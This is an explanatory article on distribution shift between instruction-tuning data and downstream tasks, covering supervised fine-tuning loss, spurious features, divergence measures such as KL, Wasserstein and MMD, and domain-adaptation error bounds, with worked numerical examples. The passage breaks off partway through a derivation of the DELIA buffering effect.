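# Distribution shift between instruction-tuning data and downstream tasks, and what fine-tuned language models learn from it

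## Instruction tuning and the distributions involved

Instruction tuning is further training that a language model receives after pretraining, using requests paired with the responses a good assistant would give. These pairs come from sources such as exam collections, web forums, paid writers and other language models, while the requests the finished model receives come from elsewhere. Any difference between the two is called distribution shift. Researchers disagree about how much harm this shift does, and about whether instruction tuning gives a model new abilities or mostly teaches it what an answer should look like.

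### From continuing text to answering requests

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts the next token well across a huge body of text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining for an open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. A model that has been pretrained but not instruction-tuned is called a base model.

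Base models continue a request as they would any other text. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) points out that a base model may follow a question with more questions, since its training text may contain lists of them. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) give examples in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*. One prompt described Clara, a student struggling with a part-time job and a heavy course load, and asked for an original solution. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B produced a question about what steps she should take. The base version of Gemma-3-12B produced marking rules that would suit an exam sheet, including partial credit for good ideas. Coding requests that ended with the symbol closing a block of code often got an empty reply, probably because the model treated that symbol as the end of a document.

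The instruction-tuned versions sometimes made the reverse mistake. When given an unfinished sentence to complete, they produced a comment on the scene or a question about what the user wanted. Tuning therefore replaces one default response with another that can also be wrong.

The line between base and tuned models is blurry. Ettinger and colleagues added instruction data to a late stage of Olmo 3's base training because a trial mix containing instruction data and worked reasoning averaged 50.7 on their base-model tests, against 48.8 for a mix of the same size without them. The word "base" is also used loosely. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) applies it to a Gemma model that Google had already instruction-tuned. An experiment that starts from such a model measures the effects of a second round of tuning rather than the first.

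### The training example and its loss

*SUPER-NATURALINSTRUCTIONS* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) contains 1,616 language tasks in a uniform layout. Each task has a plain-language definition (56.6 words on average), worked examples of correct and incorrect answers, and inputs with acceptable outputs. Chat-style collections have a looser format. A typical item is an instruction such as "Summarise this complaint in one sentence", the text of the complaint, and one response. Collections also vary widely in size. Among those used in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues, 2025), LIMA has about 1,000 pairs and Tülu-v2 has 326,000.

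The usual way to train on such pairs is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of the supplied response. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_1,\dots,y_T$ for the tokens of the response and $\theta$ for the model's weights. The loss on one pair, the number that training tries to lower, is

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

If a model gives the three tokens of a response probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, their negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the loss is the average, 0.77. The second token contributes most because the model gave it the lowest probability, and training pushes hardest to raise that probability. Each prediction depends on the earlier tokens of the supplied response, even where the model would have generated different ones.

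By convention, the model sees the prompt, but the prompt does not count towards the loss. *How Far Can Camels Go* (2023) multiplies the loss by 1 on response tokens and by 0 on all others, and uses markers in the text to show where the user's message ends and the assistant's begins. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) describes including the instruction in the loss as an option, and *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) proposes doing so, leaving out only the template markers.

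Chatterjee and colleagues tried 35 weightings of prompt and response tokens on every combination of five models and three datasets, for a total of 525 training runs. The conventional weighting did not have the best average score in any of the 15 combinations, and the best weighting beat it by a relative 6.55% on average. Some of that margin arises because the best weighting was chosen from 35 using the test scores, while the conventional weighting was a single fixed setting. Many experiments save computing power with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the model's original weights fixed and trains a small set of added ones.

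The loss falls whenever the model better predicts the supplied tokens, whether or not the response is true. The model therefore learns from false sentences in the data in the same way as from true ones, and it also learns patterns such as a habitual greeting or a fixed response length.

### Three distributions and four kinds of shift

A distribution, here, is an assignment of probabilities to texts. Three of them matter for everything that follows.

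- **The tuning distribution** covers the instructions and responses from which the fine-tuning data come.
- **The target distribution** covers the requests and correct responses in the task the model is meant to serve.
- **The model's own distribution** is the set of probabilities the model gives to responses before the fine-tuning in question.

*DELIA* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar set of three distributions. Developers want low loss on the target distribution, but they cannot compute it, so they minimise loss on the tuning set and hope that it is a good proxy. Zeng and colleagues also conjecture that the target is closer than the tuning set to the general distribution of an already trained model (in KL divergence, defined in the next section), because the fixed phrasings of a tuning set are rare in general use. They base this on experience and did not measure it.

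The model's own distribution needs separate treatment because a correct response that is typical of the target can still be one the model would hardly ever write. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) says this mismatch may damage abilities the model already had.

The tuning data differ from the target task's data when, for example, an online shop tunes a model on its archive of customer emails and then uses it in live chat.

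| What differs | Archived emails (tuning) | Live chat (target) |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of tasks | 80% delivery, 20% refunds | 20% delivery, 80% refunds |
| Wording of instructions | "Dear Sir or Madam, order 5512 has not yet arrived" | "wheres my parcel" |
| Answer format | A signed letter | One or two sentences |
| Correct answer | Returns accepted for 30 days | Returns accepted for 14 days |

A change in the mix of requests can lower the shop's score even if the model's behavior stays the same. If the model succeeds on 95% of delivery questions and 60% of refund questions, it succeeds on 88% of requests in the email mix and 67% in the chat mix. Training on more refund emails might fix this drop.

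The new returns policy changes the right response to the same request, so training on more archived emails would only reinforce the old rule. The mix and wording of requests are described by $p(x)$, the probability of a request, while the format and correct answer are described by $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of a response given the request. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) describes instruction tuning as estimating $p(y \mid x)$.

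### Biased features

Suppose the shop also wants a model that labels product reviews as positive or negative. In the tuning data, 200 reviews contain the word "not", and 180 of those are negative, so the rule "not means negative" is right for 90% of them. The shop then applies the model to reviews from another site, where happy customers write "could not be better" as often as unhappy ones write "did not work". Only half of the reviews with "not" are negative there, so the rule's accuracy on them drops to 50%, the same as random guessing.

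The rule is a biased feature, a pattern that predicts the response in the tuning data but doesn't determine whether the response is correct. Whether a review is negative depends on what "not" negates. The term comes from Zeng and colleagues, who contrast biased features with "ideal" ones that would let a model do the task given any instruction with a similar meaning.

"Not" means the same thing on both sites, but the people who use it differ. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, analyzes this in a toy grammar of restaurant reviews, where negation carries no information about the label only if it appears equally often in positive and negative reviews. Real text will almost never be so balanced, so such correlations appear even in carefully collected data.

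A test set from the same source will not expose the rule, because the rule is right 90% of the time there too. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) shows that more data from that source does not help either. With 2,000 such reviews, about 1,800 would still be negative.

Researchers disagree about which patterns count as spurious correlations, and *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) finds several definitions in use. *Less Learn Shortcut* (2022) calls a word biased if it occurs at least 3 times and at least 80% of its occurrences fall under one label. By that definition, 15,866 of the 58,230 words in its Chinese question-matching data are biased, and "not" would be too in the shop's reviews.

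Gardner and colleagues go further and treat every correlation between a single word and a label as spurious in language-understanding tasks, even the one between "amazing" and a positive label. Eisenstein doubts that all such correlations carry the same risk. He observes that it is much easier to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza than reviewers who use "amazing" as a complaint. It seems right that telling risky correlations from harmless ones takes knowledge of the task, since counting how often words and labels occur together can only identify candidates.

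Biased features occur in free-form answers as well as in labels. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) built arithmetic training sets in which correct answers fell between 1 and 5 by adding a last step to ordinary word problems, such as dividing the result by 20. A model could lower its loss on that data by favouring small numbers. Testing whether it does so requires cases in which the small number is wrong.

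### Format, knowledge and capability

A model asked how many feet there are in 3 miles, and told to reply with the number alone, should answer "15,840". If it replies "There are 15,840 feet in 3 miles", it has the right number but hasn't followed the format instruction. If it replies "15,480", it has followed the instruction but has the wrong number. A scoring program that accepts only the exact string would mark both replies as failures, though only the second casts doubt on the model's arithmetic.

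Converting 3 miles to 15,840 feet requires knowing that a mile has 5,280 feet and being able to multiply. A reply of "15,000" would suggest that the model learned the wrong figure, 5,000 feet to a mile, while "15,480" looks more like a multiplication error. A capability is the ability to produce correct responses to new cases of a task once the required format is known, so one right answer doesn't establish it. A model that had only memorised 15,840 from its tuning data would fail to convert 7 miles.

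Format alone can change a benchmark score enormously. In small trial runs for Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues trained on instruction data with and without the special tokens that mark turns in a chat. The model scored 49.43 on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, when trained without the tokens and 0 when trained with them. It had begun to emit the tokens in its answers, which the scoring program could then no longer read, so the 0 did not measure its ability to do arithmetic. Training with the same chat layout in ordinary text gave a score of 46.02.

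They also found that their training data contained all of GSM8K, yet a model trained without the leaked problems did better on it. They cite an explanation from the developers of Marin, another open model, that the leaked copies were formatted differently from the test.

A model that is good at a task may still not follow the instruction it is given. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) gives small models instructions that conflict with the usual way of doing multiple-choice questions, sentiment labelling and mathematics, and tests whether they comply or do the task as usual.

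Zeng and colleagues argue that tuning mostly fits a model to a task's format because the model learns biased features from the data instead of ideal ones. Their experiments cannot establish this for instruction tuning as a whole, since they began with chat models that had already been instruction-tuned. One claim can also be true without the other, because a model might learn the "not" rule and still get better at judging reviews.

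The evidence therefore needs to show whether the gap between the tuning and target distributions causes models to learn biased features. It also needs to show whether tuning adds capability or, as the superficial alignment hypothesis holds, mainly selects the format in which a model uses what it learned in pretraining.

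## How the gap between two text distributions is measured

Several formulas measure the difference between two distributions as a single number. The choice of formula matters because removing one rare task from the tuning data changes some of these numbers modestly but makes another infinite.

The measures are all easy to compute by hand when there are only three tasks. Suppose that in the tuning distribution $P$, 60% of requests ask for classification, 30% for an answer to a question and 10% for a piece of writing. In the target distribution $Q$, the shares are 20%, 30% and 50%.

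### KL divergence and its two directions

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, from $P$ to $Q$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from $P$ to $Q$ is the average extra log-loss a predictor incurs by using the probabilities in $Q$ when the data come from $P$. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If $P$ is the tuning distribution and $Q$ is the target, classification contributes $0.6\ln(0.6/0.2)=0.659$, question answering contributes nothing because its share is the same in both, and writing contributes $0.1\ln(0.1/0.5)=-0.161$. The sum is 0.498 nats. If the two distributions are swapped, classification contributes $-0.220$ and writing $0.805$, for a total of 0.585 nats.

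The second direction is closer to the situation of a deployed model, which is trained on the tuning data but receives requests from the target. However, it becomes infinite if the tuning data lacks a task that occurs in the target. For example, if the tuning data contained no writing and its shares were 0.7, 0.3 and 0, the writing term would be $0.5\ln(0.5/0)$, which is infinite, because a predictor that had learned these shares would give probability zero to something that happens half the time. The KL divergence from tuning to target would rise only to 0.877, because every task in the tuning data would still occur in the target.

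A common remedy, called smoothing, replaces the zero with a small number, but the result then depends heavily on the number chosen. If writing's share is set to 0.001 and that amount is subtracted from classification's share, KL(target to tuning) is 2.86 nats. With 0.000001 instead, it is 6.31 nats. A large KL value computed from sparse data may therefore reflect the smoothing more than the data.

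### Total variation, Jensen–Shannon divergence and Wasserstein distance

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. In the example it is $(0.4+0+0.4)/2=0.4$, the share of probability that would have to move between tasks to turn one mix into the other. It runs from 0 to 1 and is the same in both directions. It depends only on the size of each difference, so a drop in a task's share from 10% to 0% counts as much as a drop from 60% to 50%.

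Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with their midpoint, which is (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) in this example, and averages the two KL divergences. These are 0.133 and 0.117, so the result is 0.125 nats. The value is always finite because the midpoint gives some probability to everything that either distribution contains. Its maximum is $\ln 2$, about 0.693, which it reaches when the two distributions have nothing in common. Total variation also reaches its maximum in that case, so neither measure shows how far apart non-overlapping distributions are.

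Wasserstein distance takes into account how far apart the outcomes are. It is the least average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other, so using it requires defining a distance between outcomes. Suppose the distance is the difference in answer length, and that classification takes 1 word, question answering 11 and writing 201. The optimal plan moves 0.4 of the probability from classification to writing, a distance of 200 words, which gives an average of 80 words. If the writing answers had 401 words, the Wasserstein distance would double to 160, while KL, Jensen–Shannon and total variation would not change. Lecture notes from the University of Illinois include among the reasons for using the measure that it accounts for the distance between outcomes and that it can compare distributions that do not overlap.

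Wasserstein distance requires a sensible distance between the possible answers, which some datasets lack. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) uses it for opinion polls whose answers run from "a top priority" to "should not be done". For the game show Family Feud, where answers such as magazines and road signs have no natural order, the paper uses total variation.

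### Maximum mean discrepancy and the proxy A-distance

The formulas so far compare lists of probabilities, but researchers usually have two samples of text instead. Two further measures compare the samples directly.

The first is maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). One can think of a function as a scoring rule that gives each text a number. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, take the largest difference between the two average scores over a restricted family of such functions. The family comes from a kernel $k$, a formula for how similar two texts are, and the squared MMD can be written in terms of average similarities:

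$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(x,x')+\mathbb{E}\,k(y,y')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y),$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are independent draws from the tuning distribution and $y$ and $y'$ from the target. Suppose the kernel is 1 for two requests of the same task and 0 otherwise. Two tuning requests match with probability 0.46, two target requests with probability 0.38, and one of each with probability 0.26. The squared MMD is $0.46+0.38-0.52=0.32$, so the MMD is 0.566.

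MMD can detect only the differences between distributions that its kernel captures. If every answer in one dataset has 100 words, while half the answers in another have 10 and half have 190, a linear kernel on length gives a discrepancy of zero because it compares only the averages, which are both 100. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) explains that some kernels, including the Gaussian, give zero only when the distributions are identical, and that linear kernels lack this property.

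The other measure is the proxy A-distance. A researcher mixes equal numbers of texts from the two datasets, trains a classifier to tell which dataset each came from, and records its error rate $e$. The distance is

$$2(1-2e).$$

The distance is 0 for a classifier that can only guess ($e=0.5$) and 2 for a perfect one. In the three-task example, the best rule for a classifier that sees only the task is to answer "tuning" for classification, "target" for writing, and either label for questions. This rule errs 30% of the time, so the distance is 0.8. That is twice the total variation, as it always is for the best possible classifier, and a weaker classifier gives a lower value.

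Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues introduced the formula in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* and tried it on financial news and biomedical abstracts. Using about 3 million features of words and their contexts, they obtained a distance of 1.796, which corresponds to a classifier error of about 5%. Some later work, including the 2020 survey *Domain Divergences* by Kashyap, Hazarika and colleagues, drops the factor of 2, so published values are not always on the same scale.

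| Measure | Tuning shares 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | Tuning shares 0.7, 0.3, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| KL, tuning to target | 0.498 | 0.877 |
| KL, target to tuning | 0.585 | infinite |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.125 | 0.247 |
| Total variation | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Wasserstein, on answer length | 80 words | 100 words |
| MMD, same-task kernel | 0.566 | 0.707 |
| Proxy A-distance, best classifier | 0.8 | 1.0 |

Removing writing from the tuning data widens the gap by every measure. Only KL divergence from target to tuning shows a difference in kind between a task the model has seen a little and one it has not seen at all.

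### Splitting the gap into requests and responses

The task shares leave out the responses. A rule of probability, the chain rule, shows how the two parts add up. For pairs of an instruction $x$ and a response $y$,

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(P(x,y)\,\|\,Q(x,y)\big)=\mathrm{KL}\big(P(x)\,\|\,Q(x)\big)+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(y\mid x)\,\|\,Q(y\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The first term measures how much the instructions differ. The second measures how much responses to the same instruction differ, averaged over instructions from the distribution named first.

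Suppose that in the original mix the responses differ only for writing requests, where half the answers in the tuning data are bulleted lists, against 10% in the target. For a writing request, the divergence from target to tuning is $0.9\ln(0.9/0.5)+0.1\ln(0.1/0.5)=0.368$. Half of the target requests are for writing, so the response term is 0.184 and the total is $0.585+0.184=0.769$. In the other direction, the divergence for a writing request is larger, 0.511, but only 10% of tuning requests are for writing, so the response term is 0.051. The mismatch in format therefore adds less to the total when it is weighted by the share of writing requests in the tuning data than when it is weighted by their share among users' requests.

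The response term is much harder to measure than the instruction term, because most tuning sets have one response per instruction and target requests often have no reference response. Kashyap and colleagues therefore assumed that the right label for a given input was the same in both domains, which sets the response term to zero. For the online shop that cut its returns period from 30 days to 14, this assumption would hide the one change that makes the old answers wrong.

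### What supervised fine-tuning minimises

KL divergence also describes what SFT does to the model. Let $p_{\text{tune}}(y\mid x)$ be the probability of a response in the tuning distribution and $p_\theta(y\mid x)$ the model's probability for it. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\ln p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=H+\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\text{tune}}(y\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(y\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

$H$ is the average entropy of the responses, the loss that would remain even if the model's probabilities matched the data's exactly. It does not depend on the model's weights, so lowering the expected loss means lowering the KL divergence from the data to the model.

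Suppose the responses to one prompt are "yes" 70% of the time and "no" 30% of the time. A model with these probabilities has an average loss of 0.611. A model that assigns "yes" a probability of 0.9 has a loss of 0.765, and the difference, 0.154, is the KL divergence. The classical approach to learning a distribution, according to *Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017), is to fit a model that makes the observed data as likely as possible.

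The identity holds for the loss summed over a response's tokens, but in practice the loss is usually averaged per token, which gives short responses extra weight relative to their length. The identity also applies to the whole tuning distribution, but training uses only a finite sample of it, which a large model can partly memorise.

The direction explains why SFT pushes hardest on supplied text that the model finds unlikely: the divergence grows without limit as that text's probability approaches zero. Nothing penalises the model directly for giving probability to responses that the data lack, except that its probabilities must sum to one. And the average runs over the tuning prompts alone, so the loss places no direct constraint on the model's answers to other prompts. (KL divergence between a model before and after tuning has another use, as a predictor of forgetting.)

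Jo trained a small Llama model on the share of people who gave each answer to 1,506 poll questions, holding some questions back. The average Wasserstein distance between the model's answers and the public's was 0.22 before training and 0.13 on the held-back questions afterwards. Minimising KL on some questions therefore brought the model closer to the public on others, though these came from the same series of polls.

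### Why text needs a stand-in

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ possible texts of 100 tokens, so two samples of long requests will share almost no texts word for word, even if the same people wrote both. Counting whole texts would therefore put total variation close to 1 and KL divergence at infinity for nearly any pair of samples. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) state in *A theory of learning from different domains* that without assumptions about the distributions, nobody can accurately estimate KL divergence or total variation from finite samples. Researchers instead replace each text with something simpler and measure the gap between the replacements.

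**Word counts** require the least computation. Kashyap and colleagues kept the 10,000 most frequent words after removing stop words, the very common words that many programs discard. Counts ignore word order, so "good but not cheap" and "cheap but not good" have identical counts. Standard stop-word lists often include "not", so removing stop words could delete the biased feature in the shop's product reviews before anyone measured it.

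**Embeddings** are lists of numbers that a neural network produces for texts, so that texts the network treats as similar lie close together. *Foundation Model's Embedded Representations May Detect Distribution Shift* (Vargas, Tsou and colleagues, 2023) compares the embeddings of training and test tweets from the Sentiment140 dataset. The 1.6 million training tweets were labelled automatically from emoticons, while people labelled the 359 test tweets, which came from searches on chosen subjects. In plots of the two main directions of variation in the embeddings, the training and test tweets visibly separated for five of six pretrained models. The paper describes this as a qualitative check, not a formal test. If the embeddings differ in distribution, the texts must differ too, but embeddings can match even when the texts differ, because the network may discard the features that distinguish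 them.

**Gradients** describe an example by the change that training on it would make to the model's weights. They reflect the response as well as the instruction, and they depend on the model, so the same two datasets can be close for one model and far apart for another. In *A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection*, Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues (2026) compare gradients, embeddings and a model's internal states as ways of choosing tuning data, and prove bounds that connect distance with loss.

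**Perplexity** is the exponential of a model's average log-loss per token. The three-token response with a loss of 0.77 in the earlier example has a perplexity of about 2.2, roughly the uncertainty of a choice between two equally likely tokens. If a language model trained on target text assigns low perplexity to a tuning example, the example probably resembles the target. But almost any model assigns low perplexity to stock phrases. Kashyap and colleagues describe an established method that corrects for this by subtracting the log-loss of a second model, trained on the source data, from that of the target model, so that only text more typical of the target than of the source scores well.

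No single measure of the gap between two text distributions is best in every setting. Kashyap and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on one domain and tested it on another, using about 130 pairs of domains. They then correlated the drop in performance with 12 measures of the gap. The tasks were part-of-speech tagging, named entity recognition, and sentiment analysis.

| Measure | Parts of speech | Names | Sentiment |
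|---|---|---|---|
| KL, word counts | 0.394 | 0.384 | 0.715 |
| Jensen–Shannon, word counts | 0.407 | 0.484 | 0.709 |
| Proxy A-distance | 0.477 | 0.426 | 0.538 |
| Wasserstein, embeddings | 0.378 | 0.463 | 0.448 |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel | 0.402 | 0.221 | 0.543 |
| MMD, rational quadratic kernel | 0.248 | 0.495 | 0.614 |
| Cosine distance, embeddings | 0.018 | 0.223 | −0.012 |

Plain word counts did best on sentiment, and changing only the kernel of MMD more than doubled its correlation with performance drops on names. Cosine distance, a widely used measure that compares the angle between two embeddings, was close to useless on two of the three tasks. A correlation of 0.5 means the measure accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the drops. Each classifier was trained on one task, so the figures may not carry over to instruction-tuned models that write free text, but they suggest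 that a single distance leaves most of the variation unexplained.

Kashyap and colleagues also checked whether each dataset formed a separate cluster. Most of the clustering scores were slightly below zero, meaning that many texts were as close to another dataset as to their own. The tuning set and the target may each be a mixture of different kinds of text, and a single distance between them averages over those kinds.

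### The sampling floor

Two samples from the same source will differ by chance. If half of all requests are for classification, one sample of 10 might easily contain 6 such requests and another 4, which gives a total variation distance of 0.2 when the true distance is 0. This error grows as the number of categories increases relative to the number of texts. A measured distance is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the same procedure gives for two samples from the same source.

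To test whether two samples differ, statisticians often pool them, split the pool at random into two new groups, and measure the distance between those groups. Repeating this many times simulates the distances that chance alone would produce, as *Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) describes. The samples count as different if the real distance exceeds nearly all the shuffled ones. *A Scalable Nystrom-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations* (2025) notes that this threshold usually depends on sample size. With enough data, even a trivial difference will exceed it. To judge how large a gap is, a researcher can instead compare it with the distance between two groups that ought to be alike.

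In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) measured this gap for user simulators, which are language models that play the part of the user. Developers train and test assistants on simulated conversations, so a gap between simulated and real users becomes a distribution shift when real people use the assistant. The researchers took 5,000 coding conversations and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat, a public collection of about a million real chats. They then gave each simulator the real users' goals and had it generate its own conversations.

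A language model then described the user's behavior in every conversation, including how the user made requests and reacted to answers. The authors embedded the descriptions, grouped them into 500 clusters, and compared the shares of real and simulated users in each cluster. They smoothed the counts before computing KL divergence so that an empty cluster would not make it infinite.

The floor is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between real conversations and those of different real users with similar goals. It was 0.028 on coding and 0.020 on writing. On coding, the closest of the 24 simulators was Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.246, nearly nine times the floor. On writing, the closest was UserLM-8b at 0.411, although its training data overlapped with the test conversations.

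The floor, the divergence between two groups of real users, depends on what one measures. On coding, it rose to 0.321 when the comparison used only the sequence of dialogue acts, such as informing or requesting. The simulators ranged from 0.505 to 0.676 on the same measure. Well over half of the lowest simulator score also appears between real people, so the score alone would overstate the gap between simulators and real users.

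The choice of stand-in mattered just as much. GPT-5.4's divergence from real users was 0.054 on the raw coding conversations and 0.248 on the behavior descriptions. Mehri and colleagues attribute the low figure to shared topics and vocabulary, which is plausible because the simulator received the real users' goals. But the descriptions depend on another language model's judgement, which could exaggerate some differences. As a check, 15 people tried to pick the odd one out from sets of three descriptions, two of which came from the same cluster, and they were right 86.7% of the time.

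Gemini 3.1 Pro was the simulator closest to real users by Jensen–Shannon divergence, yet a simple classifier on the same embeddings told its coding conversations from real ones with 96.4% accuracy. That corresponds to a proxy A-distance of 1.86 out of a possible 2. The classifier can combine many slight cues that clustering obscures. Which figure is more useful depends on whether an assistant trained on the simulated conversations would pick up those cues, which neither distance measures.

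### From divergence to error

The best-known link between divergence and performance is a bound that Ben-David and colleagues proved for classifiers with two possible outputs. Let $\varepsilon_S(h)$ be the error rate of a classifier $h$ on the source data, here the tuning distribution, and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ its error rate on the target. For every classifier in a class $\mathcal{H}$,

$$\varepsilon_T(h)\le \varepsilon_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T)+\lambda.$$

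The divergence $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ is twice the largest change, between source and target, in how often any two classifiers in $\mathcal{H}$ disagree. The last term is the error of the best joint predictor,

$$\lambda=\min_{h'\in\mathcal{H}}\big[\varepsilon_S(h')+\varepsilon_T(h')\big],$$

which is the lowest total error that one classifier can have on the two distributions together. If the source error is 5%, half the divergence is 0.10 and $\lambda$ is 0.04, the target error is at most 19%. When researchers estimate the divergence from samples, the bound gains a further term that shrinks as the samples grow.

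To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the best joint predictor. On the source, $h$ and $h^*$ can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most $\varepsilon_S(h)+\varepsilon_S(h^*)$. On the target, this rate differs by at most half the divergence. Since $h$ can be wrong on the target only where it disagrees with $h^*$ or where $h^*$ is wrong, its target error is at most the target disagreement rate plus $\varepsilon_T(h^*)$, which gives the bound.

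Unlabelled text is enough to estimate the divergence, but estimating $\lambda$ requires correct answers from the target, and a large $\lambda$ can make the bound useless by itself. Suppose every customer of the online shop asks whether a parcel that arrived 20 days ago can be returned, which the archived policy allows and the new one doesn't. The requests are identical, so the divergence is zero. Any classifier that is right on the archive is wrong in the chat, so $\lambda$ is 1. The bound then permits a target error of 100%, which is the error a model trained perfectly on the archive would have.

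The stand-in can create the same problem where none existed. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give an example with inputs on a number line. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and those above −½ should be labeled 1. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and those below 1½ should be labeled 1. A single rule that assigns label 1 to inputs between −½ and 1½ labels both sets correctly.

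Shifting the source inputs up by 1 and the target inputs down by 1 makes both fill the interval from 0 to 1, so every measure of divergence between them is zero. But the correct label is 1 above ½ in the source and 1 below ½ in the target. Any prediction at a given point is therefore right in one domain and wrong in the other, so a classifier's two error rates add up to exactly 1, and reducing one increases the other.

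Ben-David and colleagues trained a part-of-speech tagger on 100 sentences of financial news and tested it on biomedical abstracts. Randomly compressing the original features into 200 numbers lowered the proxy A-distance from 1.796 to 0.223, but raised the target error from 25.3% to 56.1%. The compression had removed the information that distinguished the domains, along with much of the information needed to tell nouns from verbs. A method that built its features from words used similarly in both domains reached a distance of 0.211 and an error of 21.6%. A smaller distance came with a lower error only when the features kept the information needed for tagging.

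A model can still succeed when the divergence is large, because the bound limits error only from above. If the tuning data contain no writing tasks, they do not determine how the model should write. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) gives an example in which two solutions fit the source perfectly but differ radically on the target, so success requires overlap between the two distributions or some further assumption. Pretraining provides such an assumption for a language model, because it has already exposed the model to a great deal of writing.

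For language models, the bound shows what can go wrong but does not usefully predict error. It covers yes-or-no outputs and classes of limited complexity, whereas a large model can tell almost any two datasets apart, which pushes the divergence towards 2 and the guaranteed error limit towards 100%. Later versions, such as those in *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024), can replace $\lambda$ with the error that each domain's correct labelling rule would make in the other, but calculating this still requires the right answers in the target. The bound is also identical for two models with the same source error and divergence, even if one relies on the word "not" and the other on what the reviewer meant.

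## Theory of biased features

The distance between two datasets does not determine which features a model will learn. In *DELIA*, Zeng and colleagues argue that fixed wording in the tuning data produces biased features and that mixing in diverse data corrects them. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) studies shifts in variables that a model's representation of the text leaves out. Reweighting the variables that the representation does include cannot fix these shifts.

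### Fixed wording and the buffering effect

*DELIA* defines $p_d$ as the ideal task distribution, which covers every instruction a user might give to request the task, $p_d'$ as the distribution of the tuning set, and $p_g$ as the distribution of general instruction data. Training on $p_d'$ instead of $p_d$ introduces two biases, one from the particular phrasing of the instructions and one from overfitting to instructions that never change.

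Suppose all 100 requests in a tuning set open with "Check this answer for errors and reply in JSON". A model can lower its loss by producing JSON whenever it sees that sentence, whenever someone asks for a check, or all the time. The tuning set can't distinguish these rules because they agree on all 100 examples.

Zeng and colleagues also rely on their untested conjecture about distance from general data:

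$$\mathrm{KL}(p_d'\,\|\,p_g) > \mathrm{KL}(p_d\,\|\,p_g).$$

The inequality fails in some simple cases. Suppose 90% of general requests are in tidy English and 10% in chat slang, while real users of the task write half their requests in each. A tuning set entirely in tidy English then has a divergence of 0.105 nats from the general data, compared with 0.511 nats for the real requests. Fixed wording has made the tuning set narrower but also more typical of general data, which seems quite possible when the general data are neatly written.

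To correct biased features, Zeng and colleagues propose mixing a large amount of diverse data into the task data. They suggest that when a model trains only on diverse examples sampled from similar language models, the gradients mostly cancel, and so do the resulting changes to the weights. When these examples are mixed with task data, those close to the task should produce smaller gradients and those very different from it larger ones. The researchers call this the buffering effect and expect it to turn biased features into approximations of the ideal ones.

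The algorithm alternates between one task example and a batch of general examples, but in practice the researchers shuffle all the examples together. They also have GPT-4 reword the task instructions, and they add a new token to the vocabulary to stand for the required format.

### Checking the derivation

The mathematical argument for buffering starts from a model $q_\theta$ that has already fitted the tuning data well:

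$$q_\theta(x)=p_d'(x)+\epsilon(x).$$

The distribution of a dataset doesn't depend on the model's weights $\theta$, so the error $\epsilon$ carries all of the model's dependence on them. The gradient of the loss on general data is

$$\nabla_\theta L(\theta,p_g)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_g}\big[\nabla_\theta(-\log q_\theta(x))\big],$$

which is correct. The next step substitutes $p_d'+\epsilon$ for $q_\theta$ and approximates the logarithm to first order:

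$$-\log(p_d'+\epsilon)\approx-\log p_d'-\frac{\epsilon}{p_d'}.$$

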